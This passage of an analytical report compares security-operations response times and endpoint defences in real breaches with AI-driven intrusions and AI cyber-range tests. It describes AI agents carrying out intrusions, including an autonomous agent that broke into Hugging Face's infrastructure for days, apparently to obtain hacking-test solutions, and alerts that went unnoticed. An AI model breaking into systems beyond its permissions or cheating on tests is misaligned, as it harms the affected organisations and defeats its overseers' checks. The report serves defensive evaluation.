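| Friday 24, 18:07 | The SOC isolates the laptop |
| Tuesday 28 | Capita notices suspicious activity on three machines and takes them offline |
| Wednesday 29, 09:22 | Capita declares a major incident |
| 17:26 | The intruder starts copying data out |
| Friday 31, 00:22–06:07 | The intruder runs ransomware and starts a mass password reset that affects 59,359 accounts |

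The SOC isolated the laptop 58 hours and 7 minutes after the alert. The intruder had taken 4 hours and 21 minutes to get an administrator's account, so isolating the laptop no longer removed the intruder. Over the following week the intruder copied about 975 gigabytes of data, including records on 6,656,037 people.

Capita said its SOC was dealing with an unusually high number of alerts in March 2023. Total alerts were up 22% compared with the previous six months, and P2 alerts had doubled. But the ICO found that the SOC had been just as slow when it was less busy. Its target was to respond to 95% of P2 alerts within an hour, but from November 2022 to March 2023 it did so for only 19% to 29% of them each month. The lowest figure was in January, which had fewer alerts than March.

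Capita's SOC often had only one analyst per shift. The ICO considered three typical for a company of Capita's size, although the number depends on how mature the SOC is. Managers knew about the problem. They received a proposal for more funding in September 2022 and approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack.

Capita objected that its one-hour response target was internal and deliberately ambitious. The ICO compared it with the published targets of 16 other security monitoring services, which ranged from 15 minutes to four hours and averaged a little over one hour. Even a four-hour deadline would have passed 21 minutes before the intruder logged in as an administrator.

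The tool's automatic response did not stop the attack either. Capita told the ICO that its EDR had stopped the malicious script immediately. The ICO noted that Capita hadn't mentioned this in its earlier answers, and found that the script had still run long enough to download Cobalt Strike and QakBot, a program that criminals often use to prepare for ransomware. If Capita is right, its EDR blocked the script only after the intruder had other tools on the laptop.

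Isolating the machine was also delayed. Capita said that its SOC couldn't remove the laptop from the network at the time, so it raised a ticket asking for this, yet the EDR vendor's data sheet advertised quarantine "with a single click". The ICO concluded that Capita could have dealt with the attack using its existing tools if it had configured them properly and responded promptly. It also thought the alert should have risen to P1 once the software found QakBot and Cobalt Strike.

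The ICO judged that a response within one hour, or even four, would probably have confined the attack to one laptop. The timeline supports this, but the fine was for two failings, slow alert handling and weak control over administrators' accounts. Capita's own security tests had identified the second by August 2022. With better control, the intruder might have needed much longer than four hours to spread beyond the laptop, and a slow SOC response would have done less harm.

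Capita also failed to contain the intruder after declaring a major incident. The data theft began eight hours after the declaration, and the intruder took most of the data the next day. By then the responders had to find every machine and account the intruder controlled, which is much harder than isolating one laptop.

Capita's monthly percentages are a rare direct measurement of $D$. Capita had EDR, a SOC and a written target, but still answered about three-quarters of its serious alerts late. Like other regulators' cases, this one can't show how common such delays are.

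### Who notices first

Mandiant's yearly figures on how victims learn of a breach cover many more organisations.

| How the victim found out, 2025 | All investigations | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or tools | 52% | 41% |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Some of the 44% of ransomware victims in the last column may have received no alert rather than ignored one, because the intruder worked on machines without agents or did nothing that a rule recognised. Mandiant doesn't separate these victims from those that had an alert and missed it, and missing logs would make the distinction difficult in some cases.

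The 52% can also include victims that missed an early alert. The federal agency missed one, but its SOC found the intruders itself 16 days later, so the agency would probably count as having detected its breach internally. Medibank and Capita probably would too. The share of victims that failed to act on an early alert could therefore be higher or lower than the share that heard about the breach from someone else.

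Internal detection rose from 43% of all cases in 2024 to 52% in 2025, and from 30% to 41% of ransomware cases. This is encouraging, but there were so few ransomware cases that a change in the mix of clients could account for much of the rise in that group. The 2025 ransomware percentages are consistent with a total of 54 cases, in which 24 victims learned of the intrusion from the attacker, 22 found it themselves and 8 learned of it from someone else.

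In Mandiant's ransomware cases, the median dwell time was 12 days when the victim found the intruder and five when the attacker announced the attack. This is probably because fast attackers finish and leave a ransom note before anyone notices them, which leaves the slower ones for the victim's staff to find. If so, a SOC that takes a week to review an alert can still catch some intruders, but it will mostly miss the quick ones.

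### Nights and weekends

Attackers often run ransomware when few people are at work. Sophos (2026) found that 88% of ransomware deployments and 79% of data thefts in its cases took place outside business hours.

These percentages need a comparison, because most of the week is outside business hours. If an organisation works 40 of the 168 hours in a week, an attacker who picked a time at random would strike outside them 76% of the time. On that assumption, an hour at night or on a weekend was about 2.3 times as likely to see a ransomware deployment as an hour of the working day:

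$$\frac{0.88/128}{0.12/40} \approx 2.3 .$$

For data theft, the same calculation gives about 1.2, which is close to no preference. Assuming a 50-hour working week would raise the ratios to about 3.1 and 1.6. Help Net Security's *Ransomware activity peaks outside business hours* (2026) notes that the cases came from 70 countries, so working hours probably varied.

The 88% figure may partly reflect effective daytime monitoring as well as attackers' preferences. If analysts stop more attacks during the day, fewer daytime attacks will reach the point where the intruder runs ransomware. Either way, most ransomware runs when a SOC that closes at six o'clock is unstaffed.

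But ransomware comes at the end of an intrusion, and the useful alerts may arrive much earlier. At Capita, the ransomware ran in the early hours of a Friday, which fits Sophos' pattern, but the first alert had arrived at 8 a.m. on a Wednesday. Night staff alone would not have ensured a response to that alert within the hour, though they might have helped later, since the laptop stayed connected for two nights.

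### The 22-second hand-off

Some criminal groups specialise in breaking in and then give their access to another group, which steals data or runs ransomware. Mandiant saw this in 9% of its investigations in 2025, up from 4% in 2022. Over the same period, the median time between the first group's entry and the second group's access fell from more than eight hours to 22 seconds.

Mandiant explains that in many cases the first group automatically installs the second group's malware. In the past, the first group more often broke in first and then advertised the access on a criminal forum. The fall in the median hand-off time to 22 seconds therefore mostly reflects a change in how the groups do business, and the second group may still wait before using its access.

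In one of Mandiant's cases, an employee visited a compromised website, and the first group's malware got onto the computer. About 70 minutes later, that group installed a tool belonging to the second. The second group began working by hand about 45 minutes after that, and went on to steal terabytes of data, destroy the backups and run ransomware.

No analyst could have read an alert and isolated the computer within 22 seconds, so only automatic blocking could prevent a hand-off that fast. In this case, though, an analyst had almost two hours before anyone began exploring the network. That would have been enough time for a SOC that met Capita's one-hour target, but not for one that left minor alerts until the next morning.

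The hand-off also undermines the usual ranking of alerts. Malware from a compromised website tends to get a low priority because it looks like a routine infection of one machine. But if the first group often works with a ransomware group, the alert may be the only warning before a major attack. Mandiant recommends treating alerts for such malware as critical when the first group has known partners.

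Raising the priority of more alerts doesn't give analysts more time, however. If half the queue is marked urgent, the label no longer helps them choose what to investigate first. Mandiant therefore also suggests giving staff a list of approved, easy-to-install programs, so that they download fewer unknown ones and the remaining alerts about unfamiliar software are more likely to point to a real threat. It concedes that such lists take a lot of time to set up and maintain.

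### One victim, two intrusions

Mandiant describes an organisation that intruders breached twice in quick succession. In the first intrusion, an employee clicked a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered version of a popular remote-access program. The first group passed its access to a second group, which moved through the network, stole a large amount of customer data and ran ransomware.

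While Mandiant was still helping the victim recover, someone there downloaded another tampered program. The first group got in again and gave its access to a different partner. The new intruders installed more malware, reached other machines and created accounts. The defenders intercepted the intruders when they tried to collect passwords and information about the network, and removed the threat within two hours of their arrival.

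Mandiant credits the security team's heightened vigilance. The victim and the method of entry were the same in both intrusions, but the outcomes were very different. This suggests that the speed of response can decide whether an intrusion becomes a disaster, even after the attackers get in.

But other changes besides vigilance could have shortened the response or slowed the intruders. The second intruders were a different group and may have been less skilled or easier to notice. Mandiant's investigators were already working with the victim and may have brought better tools. The victim may also have changed passwords and tightened settings after the first attack.

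Mandiant also chose this case to illustrate a lesson. It doesn't say how many other clients suffered a second intrusion while on alert, or how many of them failed to stop it. Even if vigilance fully explains the outcome here, a team recovering from ransomware works at a pace it can't keep up for a year.

Even this team missed the earliest warning. It reacted to what the second group did in the network. Mandiant says catching the tampered download could have limited the damage to one machine.

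## What AI-driven intruders have met in real networks

People chose and carried out most of the steps in the breaches described so far. Since September 2025, AI companies, victims and security firms have reported intrusions in which an AI system carried out many of the steps. To compare these with a fully configured range, we need to know what defences each victim had, whether those defences blocked the intruder or only raised alerts, who first noticed the intrusion, and how long that took.

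The published accounts answer few of these questions, partly because most come from someone other than the victim. The table covers three cases for which a company has published a detailed first-hand account.

| Case | Victims' defences | Did they block or alert? | Who noticed first? | How long did it take? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 espionage campaign, 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic, unless a victim noticed earlier | Not disclosed |
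| FortiGate campaign, early 2026 | Weak passwords on firewalls; some patched systems and closed ports behind them; EDR not disclosed | Patches and closed ports stopped some attacks; alerts not disclosed | Amazon, unless a victim noticed earlier | Not disclosed; the campaign lasted over five weeks |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | A SIEM, monitoring of running programs and AI-assisted sorting of alerts | Several tools alerted; a block on some outbound traffic did not end the attack | Hugging Face | About two and a half days from entry to cut-off |

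### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

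Human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking into it. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, which included finding flaws, writing exploits, trying stolen passwords on other systems and sorting stolen data.

According to Anthropic, Claude typically took one to four hours to find a flaw, write an exploit, get in and look around, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. Taking data from a database typically took two to six hours, including creating a new user account so the group could return. A SOC that met Capita's one-hour target could have interrupted either stage if its tools had raised an alert near the start. Anthropic does not say whether any victim had EDR or received an alert.

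The victims' security agents may have had little to detect. The group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools for scanning networks and cracking passwords, and had its own dedicated machines to run them on. An agent on a victim's server can't record a program running elsewhere, but it may record the resulting logins and commands.

Anthropic noticed the campaign because the group was using its model, sometimes at several requests per second. Over ten days, the company banned accounts and notified affected organisations. Some of them may have learned of the intrusion only then, but others may already have found it.

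The campaign is unusual because we know roughly how many organisations the group attacked. If "a handful" means four to six, the group got into 13–20% of them. But we can't credit the victims' defences with all the failed attacks, because Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, and Anthropic's bans may have ended some attacks early.

### The FortiGate campaign

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a less skilled attacker. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. The owners had left the firewalls' management login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no two-factor authentication.

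A person ran this campaign, so it was AI-assisted rather than AI-driven. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write tools and plan attacks. In one case, the attacker gave an AI service a map of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines.

The attacker's first step took place on a firewall, where EDR usually could not record it. The stolen firewall settings contained passwords and network maps, which the attacker used to enter the internal networks. There the attacker copied complete password databases from several victims' Active Directory servers and targeted their backups, as ransomware groups often do. Those servers could have run EDR agents. AWS lists signs of this activity that defenders can monitor, but doesn't disclose whether any victim had an agent on the affected servers or received an alert.

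AWS confirms that when the attacker met stronger defences, they "simply moved on" to softer targets. The attacker's notes record failed attacks on patched services, closed ports and operating systems that didn't have the flaw. In those notes, the attacker described one confirmed victim's important systems as "well-protected".

This is good evidence that basic security helps against this kind of attacker, because the failures come from the attacker's own records. It is much weaker evidence about EDR. AWS mentions "more sophisticated defensive measures" without listing them, and the specific failures it describes involve patches, ports and unsuitable exploits. Also, when an attacker's program suddenly stops, the attacker may not know whether EDR blocked it or it crashed.

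The attacker may also have given up for lack of skill. AWS says the attacker could not fix failed exploits or find another approach when the AI's plan didn't match the network. A more capable AI system running the intrusion itself might have kept going.

### Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the most informative of the three cases because the victim published its own account. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company didn't yet know which model the system used. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials it had found while investigating its own AI agents. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), Hugging Face had already revoked them, and OpenAI then realised that the two companies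 were investigating the same incident.

The intruder entered through the system that processes datasets. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), an account by the IT company noze of the victim's later technical report, explains that a filter there restricted which web addresses a dataset could load from. The filter didn't cover files on the machine itself, and the AI agent was able to read passwords and other secrets.

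By 19:53 UTC on Saturday 11 July, the AI agent had full control of one machine. At 22:43 it used a stolen credential to gain administrator access to several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. The account had that access because of a setup error. Hugging Face's security team cut off the agent's network access on Monday 13 July, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day. Tech Trenches' blog post *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* dates containment to 16 July, but that is the date of the public disclosure.

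Tildes' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face's estimate that the AI agent spent roughly two and a half days inside the company's infrastructure. That is close to the median dwell time of three days that Sophos reported for ordinary attacks in 2025. The attack moved quickly once it had found a way through, but the defenders still had a whole weekend to notice it.

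Hugging Face's security tools did detect signs of the attack. According to noze, several layers produced signals during it, including the SIEM and the software that monitors running programs, but the signals weren't given a high enough priority and nobody connected them while the attack was under way. Tech Trenches says instead that the company's AI security software connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. SANS, a security training organisation, says each early probe was too minor to pass the threshold for escalation.

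Hugging Face's disclosure gives some support to both versions. The company credits AI-assisted sorting of alerts with connecting the signals and revealing the breach, but doesn't say when this happened. It has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change might have saved more than a day if the software had connected the signals by Saturday, but it would have made no difference if each signal still looked minor then, because none would have triggered a page.

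In either version, the tools were running and recorded some of the attack, but the sixth condition was not met. By noze's daily counts, about two-thirds of the AI agent's recorded actions took place on Saturday and Sunday. A test with an analyst always at the console would leave out the delay that mattered most here.

The volume of activity also made the response harder. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. A simple search had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that this analysis recovered, so an organisation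 that replaced only those would have left the rest usable.

Most of the AI agent's actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reports, but it kept trying other routes, whereas the FortiGate attacker gave up when the standard methods failed. This difference matters when defences are partial. If one server among 500 is unprotected, an intruder who tries five machines and leaves will probably miss it, but one who tries every machine will find it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the FortiGate attacker could choose among thousands of firewalls, while the AI agent wanted something it believed Hugging Face held.

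The AI agent did limited damage. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to contain material from hacking tests, including solutions. Hugging Face believes the agent was trying to cheat on such a test. Sophos later called the incident early evidence that ordinary security practices work against AI attackers too. But the agent had administrator's powers over several clusters, so the damage may have been small mainly because its goal was narrow. An intruder running ransomware might have caused far more harm in the same weekend.

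### Other attacks in 2026

Several later reports describe AI systems working with less human help. In November 2026, Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant reported that attackers had begun letting AI agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes their main example, exploit_agent, which Google found on an attacker's unsecured server.

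When a software maker announces a security patch, exploit_agent compares the program's code before and after the patch to find the flaw. It then writes an exploit and runs it against organisations without waiting for a person. The server also held stolen data and scripts for installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server from outside. An organisation that hasn't installed the patch could still detect a webshell if its web server has a working security agent. Google's evidence comes mainly from the attacker's side, so it shows more about what the operator ran than how victims' defences responded.

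Other attackers use open-source AI tools designed for authorised security testing. The FBI warned on 13 November that attackers had been using one of these tools, ARTEX, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Google says such tools currently "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, but it expects them to become stealthier.

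Fast, noisy intruders could widen the gap between results on a fully configured range and results in a real network. An AI system could do badly against a complete defence because it is noisy, and still do well against an organisation that isn't watching. For example, if a company doesn't answer alerts until Monday morning, the noise does the intruder no harm over the weekend.

The most worrying reported time comes from an August 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program for managing printers. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports findings from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet attack traffic. The attacker began four days after two flaws became public and hit hundreds of organisations. It went from a first foothold to a domain administrator's account within minutes, while a similar step at Capita took 4 hours and 21 minutes. An attack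 that fast leaves analysts almost no time to respond, so the defence would depend mostly on automatic blocking and on how well the organisation protected its administrators' accounts.

GreyNoise says only that the attacker *likely* used AI, and the uses it describes are building and testing exploits and listing targets. An ordinary script can also take over an administrator's account in minutes on a badly set up network, so the speed may be due as much to good preparation and weak networks as to AI.

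Clark's *AI agent at the wheel*, from the cloud security company Sysdig, describes another fast intrusion. An AI agent broke in through a flaw in marimo, a programming tool, and copied an internal database within an hour. Many security operations centers would be too slow to stop this, though a team with a 15-minute response target would still have a chance.

Companies' claims to have seen the "first" fully autonomous attack are a poor guide to how common such attacks are. Anthropic used the word "first" for GTG-1002, where humans approved major steps. According to Fortune (2026), Sysdig claimed in July 2026 to have seen the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, which it named Jadepuffer. Google used the word in November for finding and exploiting flaws with no human involved. These claims refer to different things, so they can all be true, and more may follow. *Autonomous AI agent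 hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported, while the investigation was still under way, that an AI agent had accessed a Spanish company's files.

### What Sophos and Mandiant saw in 2025

Two of the largest sets of breach investigations contain almost no sign of AI-driven intruders. In cases from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, Sophos responders verified one use of generative AI by an attacker, a deepfake video sent over social media. The target reported it to the SOC, and it did not require an incident response investigation. Sophos concluded that AI had added speed and volume to attacks, especially phishing, but that autonomous AI attackers had not yet appeared.

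Based on its 2025 investigations, Mandiant similarly attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures, and it does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". It did find attackers using AI in smaller ways. For example, a password-stealing program called QUIETVAULT looked for AI tools on infected machines and used them to search for configuration files.

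Neither statement conflicts with Anthropic's account of GTG-1002, even though both periods include September 2025. The group got into only a handful of organisations, and perhaps none of them hired Sophos or Mandiant. A victim's investigators may also have found the intruder's traces without realising an AI system had produced them.

That second possibility limits what we can conclude from the Sophos figure. Let $x$ be the share of breaches that an AI system drove, and $d$ the chance that an investigator recognises such a breach. If Sophos' 661 cases were a random sample of breaches, the chance of recognising none would be

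$$(1 - d x)^{661} .$$

This falls to 5% when $dx$ is about 0.45%. If investigators always recognise an AI-driven breach, we can be fairly confident that fewer than 0.45% of breaches were of this kind. The limit rises to 4.5% if they recognise one in ten, and to about 45% if they recognise one in a hundred, in which case we learn very little.

Nobody has measured $d$. It is probably low when an AI system uses the same tools as a person at a similar pace, because the model runs on someone else's computers and the victim's logs contain only its commands. Sophos says it is nearly impossible to prove that AI wrote a phishing email. An AI system that sends several requests a second is easier to recognise, and Hugging Face correctly identified its intruder as an AI agent before OpenAI came forward.

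Even so, AI-driven intrusions were probably rare in 2025. Sophos found that attackers mostly used the same tools and methods as in earlier years, and had little reason to change because these still worked. But the Sophos and Mandiant statements are now out of date. The period Sophos studied ended more than eight months before the Hugging Face breach, and Mandiant itself helped to report the live use of AI agents in November 2026.

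Google's view of how intruders get in has changed less. In the November report, it said intrusions still worked the same way, with attackers using stolen passwords and unpatched systems, and that the new difficulty was speed and scale. If so, the gaps investigators found in 2025 are still relevant to AI-driven intruders. How often each gap leads to a breach may have changed, because an intruder who can test more systems in a night will find more of them.

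### The intrusions nobody reports

Many other attacks would not be discovered in the ways the known cases were. GTG-1002 used Anthropic's model, so Anthropic could see the group's requests. Amazon and Google each found an attacker who had left a server open to the internet. Hugging Face noticed its own intruder, but it has AI-assisted monitoring and staff who can analyse thousands of log entries, which most small companies lack.

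Known cases of AI-driven intrusion probably overrepresent careless intruders and watchful victims. If a criminal runs an AI model on private, well-secured machines and breaks into a company with no working security agents, the AI developer has no requests to examine, researchers have no open server to find, and the victim receives no alerts. The company may learn of the attack if the criminal demands a ransom, but an intruder who quietly copies files could go undetected for years.

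Attacks that fail early are also missing from the public cases, as they are from investigators' caseloads. An analyst who sees a blocked program has little reason to ask whether a person or an AI system sent it. Well-configured EDR could have stopped thousands of AI-driven attacks without any of them becoming public.

Missing the blocked attacks makes AI-driven intruders look more successful than they are, while missing the unnoticed ones makes them look less common and less stealthy. These errors are in opposite directions, but we can't assume that they cancel out, because nobody knows how many attacks are in either group.

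Attackers' own records can fill part of the gap, since they include failures. AWS learned from such records that the FortiGate attacker had met patched systems and closed ports. But an attacker usually can't see the victim's security console. If an analyst in an affected company received an alert and changed a password, the attacker's notes might record only that the password had stopped working.

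To estimate $p_s$ for an AI-driven intruder, we need to know the posture, how many attacks were made on organisations with that posture, and how many succeeded. For GTG-1002 we have rough numbers of attacks and successes but no postures. For the FortiGate campaign we know how many firewalls were compromised, but not how many attempts were made, and we know little about the defences behind the firewalls. For Hugging Face we know part of the posture, but that was only one attack on one company. A cyber range can supply all three, because the testers set the defences and count every attempt.

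## What defences AI test ranges contain, and what they have measured

A range with no defences cannot overstate the resistance that an AI-driven intruder would meet in a real network. The Last Ones, the range AISI used to compare AI models in spring and summer 2026, had no defensive tools and nobody watching it. Other tests have since added endpoint protection, automatic response or an AI defender.

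### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a small company's network. Experts arranged its vulnerabilities into a 32-step chain, and the AI agent starts with access to the network. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the chain, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had finished 6 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, two versions with the same true success rate of 45% would still differ by at least three successes about 26% of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower, a range that no model had completed before. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that by the summer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed The Last Ones.

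In July, AISI warned that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that AI agents faced no penalty for triggering alerts. So none of the six conditions for stopping an intruder held, and nothing disconnected machines from the network during an attack.

These success rates estimate $p_s$ for an organisation with no defences, on a network where someone has planted a route to the goal. An unrealistically complete defence can't have lowered them. They are more likely to be too high, since most real companies have at least some security tools.

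### Endpoint protection with nobody watching

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first results from a harder range, which AISI built with SpecterOps, a US security company. SpecterOps also designed and built AISI's earlier ranges, according to its *Cyber Ranges for AI*. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* says that work on the harder range took five months, and that the NCSC reviewed the design without finding a complete route to the goal.

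Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate Windows directories for corporate, management and research systems. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, and the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic and runs automated endpoint protection. The AI agent starts on its own Linux machine with no Windows passwords, and has to obtain the scrambled form of the research administrator's password.

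GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so we can be fairly confident that its true success rate on this range is above about 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

The complete defence in this test can't have hidden much of the danger from the two Astra models, because they nearly always succeeded despite it. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly completed The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy, so a test on Zero Energy alone, the harder range, would have made it seem to pose no threat even to companies with much weaker networks. We can't tell how much of the difference between its results on the two ranges came from endpoint protection, because Zero Energy also has many other controls and no planted route.

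Some of the range's settings made the attack easier. Help Net Security reports that AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored logins, because it worked badly on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings gave the models access to internal servers that they should have had to work to reach. Mathur quotes AISI describing this as a position of "assumed compromise". AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test one starting point outside the network and one inside.

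AISI's review had missed the router error, according to Diario TI. So Zero Energy not only lacked a SOC but was also misconfigured by accident, much like real networks with forgotten servers and exclusions.

The lack of a SOC matters because the attacks were slow. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours. If the endpoint protection had raised a clear alert in the first hour, a SOC that met Capita's one-hour target would have had time to investigate. A company that leaves its console unattended from Friday evening to Monday morning would give either model enough time for a typical run.

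Peter Haigh of the NCSC made a similar point, according to Diario TI. He said such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. We can't tell from Zero Energy how often they would.

### Automatic response in a commercial product

Prinos and Brush tested an automated attacker against Microsoft Defender XDR, a product that many companies use and that includes Microsoft's EDR. The attacker was NodeZero, an automated testing product from their employer, Horizon3.ai. Defender protected a network of seven Windows machines and one Linux machine. The network used Game of Active Directory, a layout designed for practising attacks.

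In early trials, Microsoft's software locked user accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's attempts to steal credentials and move to other machines. Several runs in a row produced almost no results. The software isolated machines before the attacker could use them, without an analyst's help, so it met part of the sixth condition. The researchers left automatic response at the vendor's default of full automation, so customers who never change the setting may have it too.

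But the product was partly responding to earlier runs, whose alerts had accumulated and raised the machines' risk scores, making the software quicker to intervene. An intruder attacking a company for the first time might therefore face a slower response than NodeZero did in those early trials. The researchers later began clearing old alerts and releasing isolated machines after each experiment. They don't say how many runs were blocked, so we can't calculate a success rate.

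Before each of their experiments, a program checks that every machine is reachable and still connected to the EDR service. If one has lost its connection, the experiment doesn't start. This makes the results easier to compare, but it also removes a gap that matters in practice, because every machine in the experiment is covered, whereas Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its cases.

The product's behaviour also changed during the evaluation, independently of the settings the researchers chose. A tester who repeats an attack may therefore face a slightly different defence each time. Prinos and Brush recommend recording which actions came from the customer's policies and which from the vendor's automatic system.

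### Ranges with AI defenders

Running a human SOC for every test is expensive, so some researchers use an AI system instead. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks on the same networks succeeded 41–100% of the time without an AI defender and 0–55% of the time with one.

These figures combine different measures. Claude Opus 4.6 captured 67 of 164 flags (41%) across eight networks on MHBench, an open-source platform, with an hour for each network. Flags are hidden strings that prove access to a machine. The 100% figure includes a two-machine lab where Claude Opus 4.5 found all five flags, and two larger networks from the company CYBER RANGES that Opus 4.6 fully compromised.

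All the attacks on defended networks used Opus 4.6. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers.

| Network | Without a defender | With a defender |
|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 with one machine defended; 0 with all defended |
| MHBench, 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 with one machine defended; 0 with all defended |
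| CYBER RANGES company, about 20 machines | 11 machines compromised | 6 against Opus 4.6; 11 against alias2-mini |
| CYBER RANGES military exercise, about 15 machines | 16 machines compromised, including one outside the original plan | 0 against either defender |

The 55% appears to come from the company network, where 6 compromised machines are 55% of the original 11. The upper limit leaves out worse results in the same experiments. With only one machine defended on MHBench, the attacker captured 60–70% of the flags. On the company network, alias2-mini didn't reduce the number of compromised machines.

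#### How the defenders won on MHBench

The MHBench results are the closest thing here to an experiment on coverage. On the six-machine network, the attacker got around one defended web server by attacking another with the same flaw. On the 30-machine network, defending one machine made almost no difference. When AI defenders could change settings on every machine, the attacker captured nothing on either network.

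On the 30-machine network, though, the defenders achieved this by changing firewall rules until every server was unreachable, which would have locked out a real company's customers and staff. Scoring is based on captured flags, with no penalty for shutting down a web shop or a payroll system, so the result overstates what a defender could do while keeping the business running.

The paper gives one result for each combination of network, defence and defending model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that defensive coverage varies from run to run and that such tests need statistical evaluation. The tests that showed the sharp fall to zero therefore need to be repeated before anyone treats that result as a reliable rate.

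#### The company and military networks

The two CYBER RANGES networks were more like real organisations. They had open-source monitoring software, including Wazuh and Velociraptor, which collect telemetry and let defenders investigate machines. On the company network, Wazuh ran on eight managed machines out of about 20. The AI defender received administrators' passwords and a map of the network, and started 30 minutes before the attacker.

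On the company network, Opus 4.6 changed the domain's passwords and blocked the attacker's address after thousands of failed logins, but it left default passwords on the monitoring tools. The attacker logged in to those tools, found an administrator's new password in the logs and took over the domain. The defence increased the time to compromise from 4 hours and 11 minutes to 12 hours and 9 minutes.

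The fall from 11 compromised machines to 6 is weak evidence by itself. An earlier undefended attack had also compromised only 6, because several workstations crashed. Each model had just one defended run, so ordinary variation could explain much of the difference.

The defence succeeded more clearly in the military exercise. Opus 4.6 tightened the firewalls beforehand, detected the attacker 32 minutes into the attack and contained it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get back in but did not compromise a machine.

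The attacker also failed against alias2-mini, but that model put its firewall rules on its own machine and watched the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to strong passwords and limits on repeated logins, which were already in place. The defended runs were also shorter, ending after 6 hours 53 minutes and 4 hours 39 minutes, while the undefended attacks took about 48 hours over five sessions to compromise everything. In the first undefended session, though, the attacker compromised three machines in just over four hours.

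Unlike an ordinary SOC, these AI defenders had advance warning of the attack, watched continuously and could change almost anything without asking a manager. The attacker was also noisy despite instructions to be stealthy, and the researchers say this probably made detection look more effective than it would be against a quieter attacker. Even with these advantages, the defenders did not always respond well. On the company network, alias2-mini detected suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, six times as fast as Opus 4.6, but then failed to change any passwords. It later locked itself out of its own machine.

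### An AI defender that reads endpoint telemetry

Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *ZERO-APT*, ran far more trials on a much smaller network, with two Windows servers. Each attack started after the intruder had broken in. Sysmon, a Microsoft program that records activity on a computer, supplied the telemetry. Claude Opus 4.7 played the attacker, the defender and a judge.

In each round, the attacker acts, the defender reads the latest minute of records and decides whether they show an intrusion, and the judge scores the defender's evidence out of 100. If the score is 75 or more, the judge cancels the attacker's gains from that round and forbids the actions it used. Otherwise the attacker keeps its gains. The scenarios include stealing credentials, moving to another server and copying out data, and are limited to 8 to 12 rounds.

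The researchers tested three levels of defence. The weakest defender had no detection rules, and its records included normal activity. The middle one had four rules and records without normal activity. The strongest also received a description of the attacker's methods. The researchers compared their own attacker, ZERO-APT, with three existing systems: Claude Code, a general coding tool; PentestGPT, which proposes commands for a person to run; and Aurora, which writes its whole attack plan in advance.

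| Attacker | Weakest defender | Middle defender | Strongest defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZERO-APT | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| Claude Code | 94% | 63% | 37% |
| PentestGPT | 70% | 41% | 12% |
| Aurora | 84% | 20% | 0% |

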